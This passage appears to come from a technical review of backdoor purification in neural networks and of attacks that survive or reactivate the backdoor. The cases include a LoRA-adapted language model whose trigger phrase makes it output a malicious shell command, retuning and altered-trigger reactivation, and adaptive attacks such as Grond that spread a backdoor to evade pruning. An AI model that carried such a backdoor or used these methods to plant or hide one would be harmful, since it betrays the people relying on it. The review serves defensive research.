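Each PAM update first moves the weights temporarily back towards W₀, where the backdoor is more active. There, the model makes more mistakes on images with the reconstructed trigger, and its gradients are larger. PAM computes the gradient at this point but applies it to the weights from before the backward step. Without that step, training would slow down as soon as the current model handled the reconstructed trigger correctly, which can happen while its weights are still close to the backdoored ones.

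FT-SAM also computes its gradients at disturbed weights, but it searches for the disturbance that most increases the loss instead of always moving towards W₀. Min and colleagues combined sharpness-aware training with the BTI-DBF images. After retuning, the resulting models regained at least 92% ASR on all four attacks, so the direction of the disturbance seems to matter.

In the table's setting, PAM models had an average ASR of 4.6% after retuning, compared with 2.2% for exact purification. PAM lowered clean accuracy by about two points. On Tiny ImageNet, the average ASR was 7.5%, and the ASR for SSBA was 14.3%.

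Varying the step size ρ tests the prediction more directly. For Blended on CIFAR-10, the ASR after retuning was 33.3% at a ρ of 0.1, 10.1% at 0.3, and 0.3% at 0.9. Clean accuracy before retuning fell from 94.0% to 92.0% over the same range. As predicted, larger steps produced models that were farther from the backdoored weights and harder to retrain.

The main CIFAR-10 results used a ρ of 0.5 for Blended and SSBA and 0.9 for the other two attacks. A defender who does not know the attack cannot tailor ρ to it. Min and colleagues suggest choosing ρ so that clean accuracy stays above a threshold such as 92%. A defender can do this, but the resulting ρ may be smaller than the attack requires. PAM also depends on BTI-DBF to find something close to the real trigger.

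### Attacks on which it fails

Zhu and colleagues identify that dependence as the weakness. They retuned defended ResNet-18 models on CIFAR-10 after ten different attacks, including several whose backdoor features overlap with those of ordinary images. Refool, for instance, uses a trigger that looks like a reflection in a window. PAM models regained 82.5% ASR on Refool, 72.7% on Narcissus and 69.6% on SIG, a clean-label attack. They averaged 45.2% over the ten attacks.

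The two papers report very different results even for BadNets, the simplest attack. In the experiments by Min and colleagues, models purified with ANP regained 100% and those purified with PAM regained 3.9%. Zhu and colleagues measured 3.6% for ANP and 58.1% for PAM, with the same dataset and type of network. Retuning results evidently depend a good deal on how the researchers trained, purified and retrained the model, so a single figure is a poor basis for ranking defences.

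Zhu and colleagues built their reference models by giving an idealised defender the real trigger, much as in exact purification, but these models also failed to resist retuning in some cases. Their ASR stayed below 3% after retuning on eight of the ten attacks, but it rose from 2.6% to 70.8% on Refool and reached 26.1% on ISSBA (another name for SSBA).

The Refool result may mean that training on the true trigger left part of the backdoor in place, or that the retuning data was enough to teach the attack to almost any model. Testing a clean model on Refool would help to decide between these explanations, but the comparison of the ten attacks does not include one. Zhu and colleagues do report in general terms that clean models resist the test.

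Their own defence, BI-BAU, does not need a separately reconstructed trigger. It alters clean images so that the backdoored model misclassifies them while a clean model would still recognise them. No clean model is available, so BI-BAU uses the model under repair in its place and alternates between altering images and training on them with their correct labels. It also adds a penalty on the weights θ:

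1 / (1 + (θ_b − θ)ᵀF(θ_b − θ))

Here θ_b are the backdoored weights and F is a matrix that describes how strongly the predictions on the altered images depend on the weights. The penalty shrinks as the model moves away from θ_b in directions that affect those predictions. A second penalty discourages movement in directions that affect predictions on clean images. Like PAM, BI-BAU aims to move the model away from the backdoored weights, but it favours particular directions instead of following a straight line.

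The version that does not require the target class had an average ASR of 12.5% after retuning, compared with 10.0% for the idealised defender. Its ASR was 11.6% on Refool but 33.8% on SIG. Its average clean accuracy was 84.2%, about six points below the undefended models. In tests on four attacks, adversarial training without the extra terms had an ASR of 65.7% after retuning. Adding the terms that target the backdoor, including the penalty above, cut this to 6.8%, which again suggests that moving away from the backdoored weights helps.

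Zhu and colleagues also looked for remnants of the backdoor without retraining, using a coefficient from 0 to 1 that measures how closely a defended model's internal activations resemble those of the backdoored model. The BadNets model scored 0.62 after ANP and 0.17 after SAU, another adversarial defence, which suggests that ANP left much more of the backdoor in place. In the retuning test, however, the attack regained 3.6% after ANP and 96.9% after SAU, so the coefficient is not a reliable substitute for retraining.

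### Five examples and one epoch

The most informative controls come from language models. Fu and Gao (2026), in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, studied backdoors in LoRA adapters, small add-ons that adapt a model to a task. Training keeps the original weights W₀ fixed and adjusts only two narrow matrices, B and A. The adapted weights are W₀ + βBA, where β is a constant. Fu and Gao trained an adapter for a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on 1,000 ordinary instructions and 50 poisoned ones. A particular phrase in the prompt then made the model reply with a malicious shell command.

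They purified it by finding, for each adapted layer, the main direction u in which a trigger changes the adapter's output, and deleting that direction from B:

B′ = (I − uuᵀ)B

Purifying the adapter reduced the attack success rate (ASR) from 60.4% to 0% over 240 prompts with 20 different endings. Fu and Gao then merged the purified adapter into the model, attached a fresh one, and trained it on five poisoned examples. After one epoch, the ASR was 100%. The original model, which had never had the backdoor, remained at 0% after the same training.

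After the second epoch, however, the original model had also reached 100%. The purified model was about one epoch ahead, and an evaluator who checked only after the second epoch would have missed this. The purified model also had a lower training loss during the first epoch, at 0.399 compared with 2.270 for the original model.

Several variants of the adapter help to explain the head start:

- Setting B to zero removed the adapter's contribution entirely. The model then learned as slowly as the original, with 0% ASR after one epoch.
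- Rotating or shuffling the poisoned B kept the overall size of the weight change but destroyed its direction. The head start disappeared.
- Adding random noise to the poisoned adapter more than doubled the size of the weight change but left the backdoor's directions in place. The ASR after one epoch was 100%.
- An adapter trained only on the 1,000 ordinary instructions gave no head start. After two epochs its ASR was 41.7%, so it was harder to poison than the original model.

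The last result is evidence that not every model adapted to this kind of task would learn the backdoor quickly. The results with the rotated and noisy adapters show that the head start depends on the direction of the weight change, not its size.

Fu and Gao also deleted trigger directions from both B and A in six successive rounds, and measured how much the trigger still changed the adapter's output as a percentage of the change in the unpurified adapter. After the first round, 58.3% remained, and one epoch of retraining gave an ASR of 100%. After the fourth, 22.7% remained and the ASR after retraining was 41.7%. After the sixth, 12.4% remained and the ASR was 0%. The model relearned the backdoor more slowly when less of it remained, which is hard to explain unless retraining builds on what is left. The ASRs are coarse because the reactivation tests used 12 prompts, but repeats of some tests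 with 50 prompts and three random seeds gave similar results.

But even after six rounds, the ASR reached 100% in the second epoch, as it did for the original model. To slow this, Fu and Gao filled the vacated directions with parts of a benign adapter. The resulting model had an ASR of 43.3% after two epochs in the larger test, but was at 100% by the third epoch on the 12 prompts. It was harder to poison than a model that had never seen the backdoor, so the change added resistance beyond what removing the backdoor would provide.

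### Deleting a backdoor's directions

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, found a related structure in models that answer questions about images. They compared the weight changes from poisoned training with those from clean training. Most of the main directions were nearly the same, within 30 degrees of each other, but at least one in each attack differed by more than 70 degrees. Their method, OrthoPurify, approximates clean training with a few steps on 64 clean samples, selects the directions D that differ by more than 50 degrees, and subtracts them:

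W_purified = W_backdoored − ΔW·DDᵀ

Removing selected directions from ΔW, the difference between the backdoored weights and the public pre-trained ones, reduced the attack success rate (ASR) to 0% for six attacks on two models and two tasks. The choice of directions was important, since removing the same number of randomly chosen directions left an average ASR of 70.7% on BadNets, with large differences between runs.

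Yang and colleagues tested OrthoPurify by measuring the ASR straight after purification and again after retraining the defended models on between 10 and 500 poisoned samples. Fu and Gao mistakenly write that the evaluation covered only the first measurement. With two other defences, Fine-Pruning and CLP, the ASR was high again after retraining on as few as 50 samples, but with OrthoPurify it rose much more slowly.

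Yang and colleagues take this to mean that an attacker would have to rebuild the backdoor from scratch. The experiment shows only that OrthoPurify leaves the attacker less of a head start than the other two defences do. Determining whether any head start remains would require a comparison with a model that was never poisoned, which the experiment doesn't include.

### What fast relearning shows

An attacker who can retrain a defended model usually does not need an old backdoor, because they can plant a new one, as Fu and Gao did in two epochs with five examples. Min and colleagues accept that changing the weights is unrealistic for many attackers, so they also built an attack that works by querying the model. A high ASR after retuning is therefore evidence about what the weights contain, not an estimate of the risk to someone who uses the model unchanged.

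The risk is more direct when the model will be trained further on data that outsiders can influence, because the residue makes an attack easier. One triggered image among 1,000 restored Blended to 99.9% in an FST model, while a clean model given the same data reached 8.1%. The attacker would still have to get that image into the training data with the right label.

Fast relearning may also occur without a surviving backdoor, because a trained network already has useful features and may learn any new pattern quickly. The clean-model control largely addresses this, since a clean model has such features too. But the clean model in the experiments by Min and colleagues had not gone through purification, which might itself make a model easier to retrain. FST, for example, replaces the last layer and rearranges the features that feed into it. An evaluator should therefore apply the same defence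 to a clean model and then retune it. If it learns the backdoor as fast as the defended backdoored model, the speed comes from the defence.

Another check is to retune one copy of the defended model with the original trigger and a second copy with an unrelated trigger that a clean model learns just as easily. If both copies learn equally fast, the model is easy to poison in general. If the copy with the original trigger learns faster, the model has kept something specific to that trigger. Min and colleagues ran neither of these controls, so their results are strong evidence of a head start but somewhat weaker evidence of its cause. The rotated adapters and gradual removal in Fu and Gao's study fill part of this gap, but only for LoRA adapters, not image classifiers.

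The amount of retraining also matters. Retraining on five BadNets images separated clean models from defended ones, but ten images might not have. With Fu and Gao's adapters, the gap seen after the first epoch had closed by the second. Reporting the ASR for several numbers of poisoned examples and after each epoch is more informative than reporting a single point, and it guards against choosing the point where a defence looks best or worst.

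A defended model that relearns a backdoor slowly may still contain part of the old one. Exact purification teaches a model that triggered images belong to their true classes, which is the reverse of what retuning teaches. The model's resistance could come partly from this opposing training, even if some of the backdoor remains, just as benign training made Fu and Gao's adapter harder to poison than the original model. Removing a backdoor should leave a model that relearns it at about the same rate as a clean model learns it. When a defended model relearns much more slowly, the defence has added resistance that could hide what remains of the backdoor, and the evaluator needs a different kind of test to check for it.

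## Altered triggers and the comparison with a clean model

Most attackers cannot retrain a defended model, but they can choose its inputs. If purification only weakened the trigger's effect, a slightly different trigger may restore the backdoor behaviour. This test does not change the weights, so a defence cannot pass it simply by making the model hard to retrain.

Suppose a model assigns an image to the target class once something raises that class's score by 10 points. The trigger originally added 20 points, but after purification it adds only 4, so the attack success rate (ASR) drops to zero. If the attacker finds a faint extra pattern that adds 7 points, the trigger and pattern together add 11, and the attack works again. The same combination fails on a clean model, where the trigger adds nothing and the pattern adds only 7. The main weakness of this approach is that a pattern that adds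 12 points would work on the clean model too, so its success would not be evidence of a surviving backdoor.

### Searching for a trigger that works again

Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, built an attack on this idea. Two of them had also worked on FT-SAM, one of the defences they set out to break. They add a perturbation Δ to the original trigger ξ and solve

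min over Δ of Σ [ℓ(f(x_{ξ+Δ}), y*) − λ log(1 − max_{k≠y*} p_k(x_{ξ+Δ}))], with ‖Δ‖ ≤ ρ

The sum runs over the attacker's images, x_{ξ+Δ} is an image with the altered trigger, and p_k is the probability the model assigns to class k. The first term falls as the model becomes more confident in the target class y*. The second term, weighted by λ, falls as the highest probability among the other classes decreases. The same Δ has to work for all images, as a trigger would.

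Without the limit ρ, the attacker could paint a bird over every picture, and any good classifier would label the result "bird". In the main tests, no pixel could change by more than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 13 of 255 brightness levels.

How the attacker finds Δ depends on their access. In the white-box version, they can read the defended model's weights but not change them, and they follow the gradient of the objective. In the query-only version, they can send images to the model and read the class probabilities. They try random changes to square patches of Δ and keep those that lower the loss, using at most 10,000 queries per image. In the transfer version, they search for Δ without using the victim's model. They apply several defences to their own copies of the backdoored model, find one Δ that works on those copies, and hope it also works on the victim's model.

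The table gives average ASRs on CIFAR-10 for ResNet-18 models and seven attacks, with a poisoning rate of 10%. The last row comes from running the same search on models that were never poisoned.

| Model | Original trigger | White-box search | Query-only search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I-BAU | 6.80% | 84.77% | 60.29% |
| FT-SAM | 4.35% | 95.97% | 75.10% |
| SAU | 2.09% | 91.48% | 43.23% |
| FST | 2.40% | 96.49% | 55.27% |
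| Never poisoned | not reported | 85.00% | 56.98% |

The clean-model results in the last row make it much harder to interpret the other results as a near-total failure of four good defences. I-BAU models were no easier to attack than clean ones when the attacker had white-box access, and SAU and FST models were harder to attack than clean ones when the attacker used queries.

The query-only search also does not work very well. After NAD, a defence that fine-tunes the model to imitate a cleaner teacher network, the original Blended trigger still had an ASR of 47.6%, while the trigger found by the search had 14.1%. The query results therefore probably understate what a competent attacker could achieve.

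In the transfer version, which uses a different kind of limit on Δ, ASR averaged 80.6% against SAU and 70.3% against FST. The published transfer results for FT-SAM match the white-box results for I-BAU to two decimal places on all seven attacks, presumably because of a copying error.

Zhu and colleagues had similar success with CLIP, a model that matches images to text. CleanCLIP, a fine-tuning defence for such models, left an average ASR of 26.8%. Altering the trigger raised this to 80.5% with white-box access and 70.2% by transfer. They did not publish a comparison with a clean CLIP model.

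### Backdoor or adversarial example?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a model answer incorrectly. Ordinary networks are vulnerable to such changes even if nobody has tampered with their training. An attacker finds adversarial examples by searching for changes that fool the finished model, whereas a backdoor is planted during training and its trigger then works without further effort. An attacker makes an altered trigger by starting with a planted pattern and adding changes found by such a search.

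When judging a defence, it is crucial to know whether an altered trigger exploits a remaining backdoor or a weakness that clean models share, even though the difference won't matter to a driver whose car misreads a stop sign. If the search for an altered trigger works equally well on a model that never had a backdoor, then better purification would not have stopped it, and planting the backdoor gained the attacker nothing.

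Zhu and colleagues ran the comparison in four settings. The figures for defended models are averages over their attacks and defences.

| Setting | White-box: clean | White-box: defended | Queries: clean | Queries: defended |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 85.00% | 93.92% | 56.98% | 59.93% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 39.76% | 71.04% | 14.02% | 40.81% |
| ResNet-18, GTSRB | 53.33% | 67.14% | 50.87% | 61.81% |
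| VGG-19, CIFAR-10 | 68.80% | 85.15% | 43.60% | 51.04% |
| Average | 61.72% | 79.31% | 41.37% | 53.40% |

A rough calculation separates the two causes. In the first setting, the white-box search succeeded on about 94% of images in defended models and 85% in clean ones. If an ordinary adversarial perturbation would have worked on that 85% in any model, the old backdoor accounts for the other nine points, or about a tenth of the successes. Averaged over the four settings, it accounts for 17.6 of 79.3 points, or 22%. For queries on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, its share is only 5%.

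This method may understate the backdoor's effect. When the ASR on a clean model is already 85%, even a fully intact backdoor can add at most 15 points. An alternative is to count only the images on which the attack fails against the clean model. The attack succeeded against the defended models on 59% of those images, and on 46% across all four settings. The old backdoor therefore seems to make a real difference on these images, but most of the headline ASR would have occurred without it.

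The Tiny ImageNet results are the best evidence that part of the backdoor survives purification. The search was much less effective against the clean model there than on other datasets, and the backdoor's share, calculated by the first method, is 44% with white-box access and 66% with query access.

However, the averages for defended models include defences that had failed to remove some of the backdoors. On CIFAR-10, Neural Cleanse left four of the seven backdoors with ASRs of 97% or more before any search, and NAD left three with ASRs of 47% or more. When only the four defences in the first table are included, the gap between the defended models and the clean model shrinks from 8.9 points to 7.2 with white-box access, and from 3.0 to 1.5 with query access. The gaps in the other settings may be inflated for the same reason.

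Purification can also distort the comparison in the opposite direction. I-BAU and SAU train a model to withstand perturbations, which should make every adversarial search harder, whether or not a backdoor remains. White-box search reached only 21.8% on an Input-Aware model purified with I-BAU, far below the average for clean models. General robustness could keep the result this low even if the backdoor survived. As with retraining, the fairer control is a clean model put through the same defence.

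It would also help to repeat the search on the defended model with a different target class. If the attacker's class is no easier to reach than the others, the old backdoor is probably not contributing. Another useful check would be to vary ρ. Zhu and colleagues found that, for every defence, white-box ASRs were low when ρ was small and approached 100% when it was large. A clean model's ASR should also rise with ρ, so the comparison should measure how much smaller ρ can be for the defended model to reach the same ASR. Zhu and colleagues published this curve only for defended models.

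Retraining separated the two kinds of model much more sharply, at least in the first epoch of the test by Fu and Gao.

### The backdoor existence coefficient

Zhu and colleagues also looked for the backdoor inside the defended models. Their backdoor existence coefficient compares a backdoored model A, the defended model D made from it, and a clean model C.

1. In each layer of A, select the neurons most sensitive to the trigger. The criterion is "trigger-activated change", which is how much adding the trigger to an image changes a neuron's activation.
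2. Run triggered images through all three models and record the activations of the selected neurons. Then use centred kernel alignment (CKA) to measure how similar D's activations are to A's, and C's to A's.
3. Rescale the result in each layer so that C scores 0 and A scores 1, and average over the layers.

CKA measures whether two networks agree about which images resemble each other. Its common linear form is

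CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

Each row of X and Y holds one image's activations in one of the two networks, each column has a mean of zero, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The value is 1 if the two sets of activations differ only by a rotation and an overall change of scale. With S(D, A) as the CKA between D and A in a given layer, the coefficient is the average over layers of

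(S(D, A) − S(C, A)) / (S(A, A) − S(C, A))

The rescaling is needed because even a clean network processes images somewhat like a backdoored one. If S(C, A) is 0.5 and S(D, A) is 0.8, the layer's score is 0.3/0.5, or 0.6.

By this measure, all the defences left some of the backdoor in place. The coefficient was relatively low for SAU, FT-SAM and I-BAU and notably high for FST. Zhu and colleagues suggest that FST mainly cuts the backdoor's activations off from the output by replacing the last layer. If so, it rearranges the earlier features less than its designers intended. For most attacks, the backdoor was easier to reactivate with white-box access in defended models with a higher coefficient. This supports the idea that the search exploits what is left of the backdoor, although each correlation is based on only a handful of defences.

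The coefficient's second step is a weakness because it picks the same neuron positions in all three models. Most neurons in D probably keep much the same function they had in A after fine-tuning, but a clean model trained separately may use the neurons in those positions for something else. S(C, A) would then be low for reasons unrelated to the backdoor, and D's score would be too high. Repeating the calculation with neurons that do not respond to the trigger would show how much of the score comes from D having been fine-tuned from A.

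This coefficient also gave results for ANP and SAU that conflicted with those of the retuning test. Calculating it requires the trigger, the original backdoored model and a clean model, so it is useful to researchers but not to someone who has downloaded a suspect model.

### Penalising patterns that fool other models

Min and colleagues designed their query-based reactivation attack to exclude ordinary adversarial examples during the search. The attacker first retrains a copy of the purified model, as in the retuning test, and then trains a small generator network φ that produces a separate perturbation for each image. These perturbations are meant to make the purified model respond to the perturbed image as the retrained copy responds to the unperturbed one.

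The first version worked on purified models, but it also fooled clean ones. Min and colleagues suspected that it was producing ordinary adversarial examples, so they added a penalty:

min over φ of E[S(f_r(x), f_p(x + εφ(x))) + α ℓ(f_e(x + εφ(x)), y)]

Here f_r is the retrained copy, f_p is the purified model, S measures the difference between their outputs, and ε limits the perturbation. The second term, which is new, uses the exactly purified model f_e as a stand-in for a clean one. This penalty grows when the perturbation makes f_e misclassify an image, and α sets its weight.

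With the penalty, the perturbations raised the attack success rate on purified CIFAR-10 models by an average of 66.1 percentage points across five defences and four attacks. They rarely worked on clean models, or on purified models when the image lacked the trigger. Min and colleagues conclude that the perturbations reflect the weight changes that reactivate the backdoor and are not typical adversarial perturbations.

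This partly answers the objection. The perturbations exploit a difference between purified and clean models, because they would have fooled both if they relied on a weakness common to all networks. But the penalty rewards the generator for finding such a difference, and any two networks differ in many ways. A generator might also learn to fool one of two clean models and not the other.

The low ASR on images without the trigger is also weaker evidence than it seems. The generator computes each perturbation from the input image, and its training includes clean images on which it should change nothing important. The generator itself could learn to recognise the trigger and add an ordinary adversarial pattern only when the trigger is present.

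A stronger control would start with a clean model and retrain a copy on enough poisoned images to install the backdoor. The evaluator would then train the generator to make the original clean model imitate that copy, with the same penalty. If this attack failed where the attack on purified models succeeded, the old backdoor would be the best explanation for the difference. Min and colleagues did not run this test. They also left defended models that had resisted retuning out of their additional experiments, since there was no reactivated copy to imitate.

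The attack's name is also slightly misleading. The final step only sends images to the victim's model, but the preparation requires a retrained copy of that model, and therefore the weights of the model or a close substitute. When Min and colleagues tested perturbations made for one defence on models purified with another, the average ASR was 32.1%.

### Triggers that share nothing with the original

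Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, drop the original trigger altogether. They argue that a backdoor is a region in the model's feature space, and that many different input patterns can lead there. To find the way, they take the average features of images with the trigger, subtract the average features of the same images without it, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a "backdoor direction" d. Their search then perturbs each clean image to maximise

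−ℓ(f(x), y*) + β⟨φ(x), d⟩

where φ(x) now stands for the image's features. The first term rewards the target class, and the second rewards movement along d. The search was effective on defended CIFAR-10 models. After NAD, the original triggers had ASRs of 8% to 10%, while the new perturbations reached 63% to 85%. After BAN, which fine-tunes a model while disturbing its neurons, the new perturbations reached 74% to 87%.

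The second term is supposed to guarantee that the search uses the backdoor. Abad and colleagues support this by moving the features of clean images along d in a BadNets model, which raised the average probability of the target class from about 7% to nearly 100%. But they also find that d chiefly raises the target class's score in the last layer. Any perturbation that produces the target class has to raise that score, so it will tend to align with d whether or not it uses the backdoor.

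On undefended CIFAR-10 models, an ordinary adversarial search that ignored d matched or slightly beat the guided search for all four attacks under the same limit on the perturbation. Abad and colleagues take this as a sign that the backdoor region is large enough for different methods to find. An equally good explanation is that both methods were finding ordinary adversarial examples. Abad and colleagues never ran the search on clean models, which they tested only with the original triggers. Those triggers naturally had no effect.

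They also tried to remove the backdoor by training on the new perturbations with correct labels. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, a new search for perturbations after this training still reached 97.2% for BadNets and 99.0% for WaNet. The survival of a large backdoor region would explain these results, but a clean model that had learned to resist one batch of adversarial examples could also easily be vulnerable to the next.

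### Later measurements and the effect of noise

Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks*, tested the query-only attack on their own pruning defence, IMS, and on FT-SAM and SAU. They used traffic-sign models with two architectures and five attacks, and allowed unlimited queries and a separate perturbation for each image. ASR averaged 60.4% for IMS, 61.1% for FT-SAM and 40.3% for SAU.

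The averages combine very different results for individual attacks. On ResNet models purified with IMS, the search reached an ASR of 98.2% for SSBA but only 19.1% for BPP, whose trigger reduces the number of colours. The ASR for IMS stayed below 50% in four of the ten cases, although Dunnett and colleagues write that it did so in half.

They did not test a clean model. The closest available figure is the 50.9% that Zhu and colleagues measured by querying a clean traffic-sign model. IMS and FT-SAM are about ten points above it, and SAU is ten points below. The comparison is approximate because Zhu and colleagues used one perturbation for all images, which is harder for the attacker.

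Dunnett and colleagues also counted how often the altered images still received their correct label. Relative to their original accuracy, SAU models lost 67% on these images, about as much as the other two, although far fewer images went to the target class. SAU therefore seems to prevent the attacker's chosen mistake better than it prevents mistakes in general. The search may not have caused all of this loss, because across the wider experiments with the same amount of clean data, the median SAU model had already lost 37% on triggered images before anyone tried to reactivate the backdoor.

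A defender can add random noise to every image that reaches the model. A query-only attacker compares the model's outputs before and after each small change, and noise makes those comparisons unreliable. Zhu and colleagues list this as a limitation of their attack, but their measurements suggest that it is a poor defence. Against an FT-SAM model, the ASR was 87.3% without noise and 88.0% with noise of up to 0.02 per pixel. At 0.05 it was still 74.6%, and clean accuracy had fallen to 70.1%. FST did somewhat better, with an ASR of 58.2% at the highest noise level, but its clean accuracy fell to 67.2%.

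## Attacks adapted to the defence

The search for an altered trigger begins after the defender has purified the model. In an adaptive attack, the attacker instead uses knowledge of the expected defence to prepare for it before handing over the data or the model.

A new or less visible attack is not necessarily adaptive. *IU* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduced an attack that can steer an image to any of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, with a separate faint trigger for each class. The triggers are trained to be faint and to fool a clean, publicly available network, and this training doesn't involve any defence. With only two poisoned images per class, the average attack success rate (ASR) was 72.0%.

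With 0.62% of the data poisoned, the ASR was about 91% before any defence and between 84% and 88% after ordinary fine-tuning, Fine-Pruning or NAD. The small drop may mean that the attack is durable or that the defences were too weak to remove any backdoor. The defender had 1% of the training data and could lose at most 2% of clean accuracy, and Lin and colleagues did not test an older attack against the same three defences.

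### Early adaptive attacks

*Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) proposes a pruning defence and then attacks it. The defence measures how active each neuron is on clean inputs and deletes the least active first, until clean accuracy falls past a set limit. This can remove ordinary backdoors because they tend to use neurons that are dormant on clean inputs. With the limit set at a 4% drop, pruning cut the attack success rate of a face-recognition backdoor from 99% to 0% and that of a speech-recognition backdoor from 77% to 13%.

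An attacker who knows that the defence deletes dormant neurons can train the network so that clean and triggered inputs activate the same neurons. Deleting dormant neurons then leaves the backdoor intact, and deleting active ones damages the model. Liu and colleagues built such a "pruning-aware" attack, which evaded the pruning defence. They then added fine-tuning after the pruning, which disabled every backdoor they tried.

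They gave their attacker full control of training. They argued that researchers should assume a weak attacker when presenting a new attack, to show that even weak attackers are dangerous, but a strong one when evaluating a defence. By this reasoning, an attack that requires control of training can disprove a claim that a defence is secure, but it doesn't show that ordinary data poisoning is a serious threat.

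Liu and colleagues also noted that researchers had proposed various defences against adversarial examples, and that others had broken them. A defence may stop existing attacks only because they share some feature that it relies on, and an attacker who knows this can avoid that feature. This lesson applies only partly to backdoors, because an attacker has to plant a backdoor before the defender acts, whereas an attacker making adversarial examples works against a finished model. The defender may use a method that nobody had published when the attacker released the backdoored model.

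Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, applied the same idea to defences that filter training data. Many of these filters work because poisoned images usually form a separate cluster from genuine images of the target class in a model's features. Qi and colleagues considered two explanations for this separation. The model may learn a trigger signal so strong that it overwhelms everything else in the image. It may also learn the trigger as a shortcut unrelated to the image's content.

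Their attack counteracts both tendencies by changing only the training data. The attacker adds a trigger to some images but gives only part of them the target label y*. If y is an image's true class, its label is

y* with probability 1 − η, and y with probability η

Training on correctly labelled images that contain the trigger discourages a strong trigger signal, because a model that always followed the trigger would misclassify them. To fit both these images and the mislabelled ones, the model has to combine the trigger with the image's content, which brings the features of poisoned and clean images closer together.

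This also tends to lower the ASR. To compensate, Qi and colleagues use weakened triggers in the training data and the full trigger at test time. Even if half of a pattern is only weak evidence for "bird", the whole pattern can be enough to make the model predict "bird". Different training images also carry different parts of the pattern, which makes them less likely to form their own cluster. Adap-Blend is the version of this attack that uses a blended picture as the trigger.

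Qi and colleagues designed Adap-Blend, also called Adaptive-Blend, to evade data filters. Min and colleagues removed the backdoor with FST, a defence that changes the trained model. Xu, Liu and colleagues found that the attack success rate (ASR) on CIFAR-10 was still 98.7% after ordinary fine-tuning.

### Stealth in input, feature and parameter space

Xu, Liu and colleagues distinguish three places where a defender might find signs of a backdoor. An attack is stealthy in input space if triggered images look ordinary to people and pass automatic filters. It is stealthy in feature space if the network's internal activations for triggered images resemble those for clean ones. It is stealthy in parameter space if no weights or neurons stand out as carrying the backdoor.

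An attack can be stealthy in one way but not another. WaNet's warped images look natural, but their features are clearly separate from those of clean images. Adap-Blend mixes the features but uses a visible trigger. Another attack, SSDT, trains the model with extra objectives that obscure the difference between clean and triggered images. Its backdoor still had an ASR of 3.3% or less after each of nine pruning and fine-tuning defences, which suggests that hiding the backdoor in feature space did little to protect it from defences that change the model's weights.

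Making a trigger harder to see may make the backdoor easier to remove. Averaged across five fine-tuning defences, the visible BadNets patch kept an ASR of 29.8%, compared with 1.6% for WaNet and 8.1% for BPP, two attacks with nearly invisible triggers. Xu, Liu and colleagues conjecture that when a trigger changes the pixels only slightly, the network must respond to it strongly to reach the target class. Pruning and fine-tuning can then act on the neurons that produce this response.

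### Trigger-activated change

To find those neurons, Xu, Liu and colleagues measured trigger-activated change (TAC), which Zhu and colleagues also used in their backdoor existence coefficient. For neuron k in layer l, with f_{l,k}(x) as its output for image x,

TAC(l, k) = average over clean images x of ‖f_{l,k}(x) − f_{l,k}(t(x))‖

A "neuron" here is a channel of a convolutional layer. Its output is a grid of numbers, and ‖·‖ measures the overall difference between the grids with and without the trigger. A neuron whose output barely changes when the trigger is added has a TAC near zero.

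They plotted TAC for 512 neurons in models with different backdoors and found that the existing attacks produced a few neurons with much higher values than the rest. In a BadNets model, pruning these neurons could remove the backdoor while preserving performance on clean images. The pruning test matters because TAC measures only how strongly a neuron reacts to the trigger, and a neuron could react without affecting the model's answer if later layers didn't use its output.

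Practical defences don't have the trigger, so they have to look for indirect signs of backdoor neurons, such as unusually large weights or high sensitivity to small changes. An attacker might therefore defeat several of these defences at once by training a backdoored model in which no small group of neurons stands out.

### How Grond spreads the backdoor

Grond is an attack for a supplier who controls the training of the model. The attacker first trains a separate, clean network g, called a surrogate, and uses it to find the trigger δ:

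min over δ of E[ℓ(g(x + δ), y*)], with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i

The same δ has to push images of all kinds towards the target class. This makes it a universal adversarial perturbation, a fixed pattern that misleads a network on many images. On CIFAR-10, ε was 8 out of 255 brightness levels, which makes the trigger hard to see. Grond is a clean-label attack, so the attacker adds δ only to training images of the target class.

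The choice of trigger pattern affects the attack's success even before any defence is applied. Random noise within the same limit gave an ASR of 1.3%, while perturbations made separately for each image gave 69.3% and the universal perturbation gave 98.0%. Xu, Liu and colleagues suggest that the universal perturbation works well because it contains features of the target class, so the model has to change less to associate the trigger with that class.

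The second part of Grond, Adversarial Backdoor Injection, alters the weights during training. After each epoch, it calculates a number s_k for every neuron, an upper bound on how much the neuron's output can change when its input changes slightly. Neurons that react strongly to a trigger tend to have a high bound. The procedure then updates the neuron's weights θ_k as follows:

θ_k ← mean(θ) if s_k > mean(s) + u·std(s); otherwise θ_k stays the same

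The means and the standard deviation are taken over the neurons in the same layer, and u sets how far above average a neuron's value must be before the procedure replaces its weights. The bound comes from CLP, a defence that prunes neurons with unusually high values, so Grond runs a version of that defence throughout training. Whenever the backdoor becomes concentrated in a few neurons, the procedure overwrites their weights, and further training has to rebuild the backdoor across other neurons. Xu, Liu and colleagues replace the weights with the layer's mean weights because training did not converge when they set them to zero.

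Spreading a backdoor's effect across many neurons makes it harder to remove by pruning. Suppose a trigger must raise the target class's score by 10 points and adds 20. If two neurons contribute 8 points each, pruning them leaves only 4 points and the attack fails. If 200 neurons contribute 0.1 points each, a defender could prune 50 of them and the trigger would still add 15 points. Pruning that many neurons might also damage the model's performance on clean images.

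Xu, Liu and colleagues used trigger-activated change (TAC) to find and prune the neurons that reacted most to the actual trigger in a model backdoored with Grond. Clean accuracy fell, so even a defender who knew the trigger could not use this method to separate the backdoor from normal behaviour.

### Twelve attacks and seventeen defences

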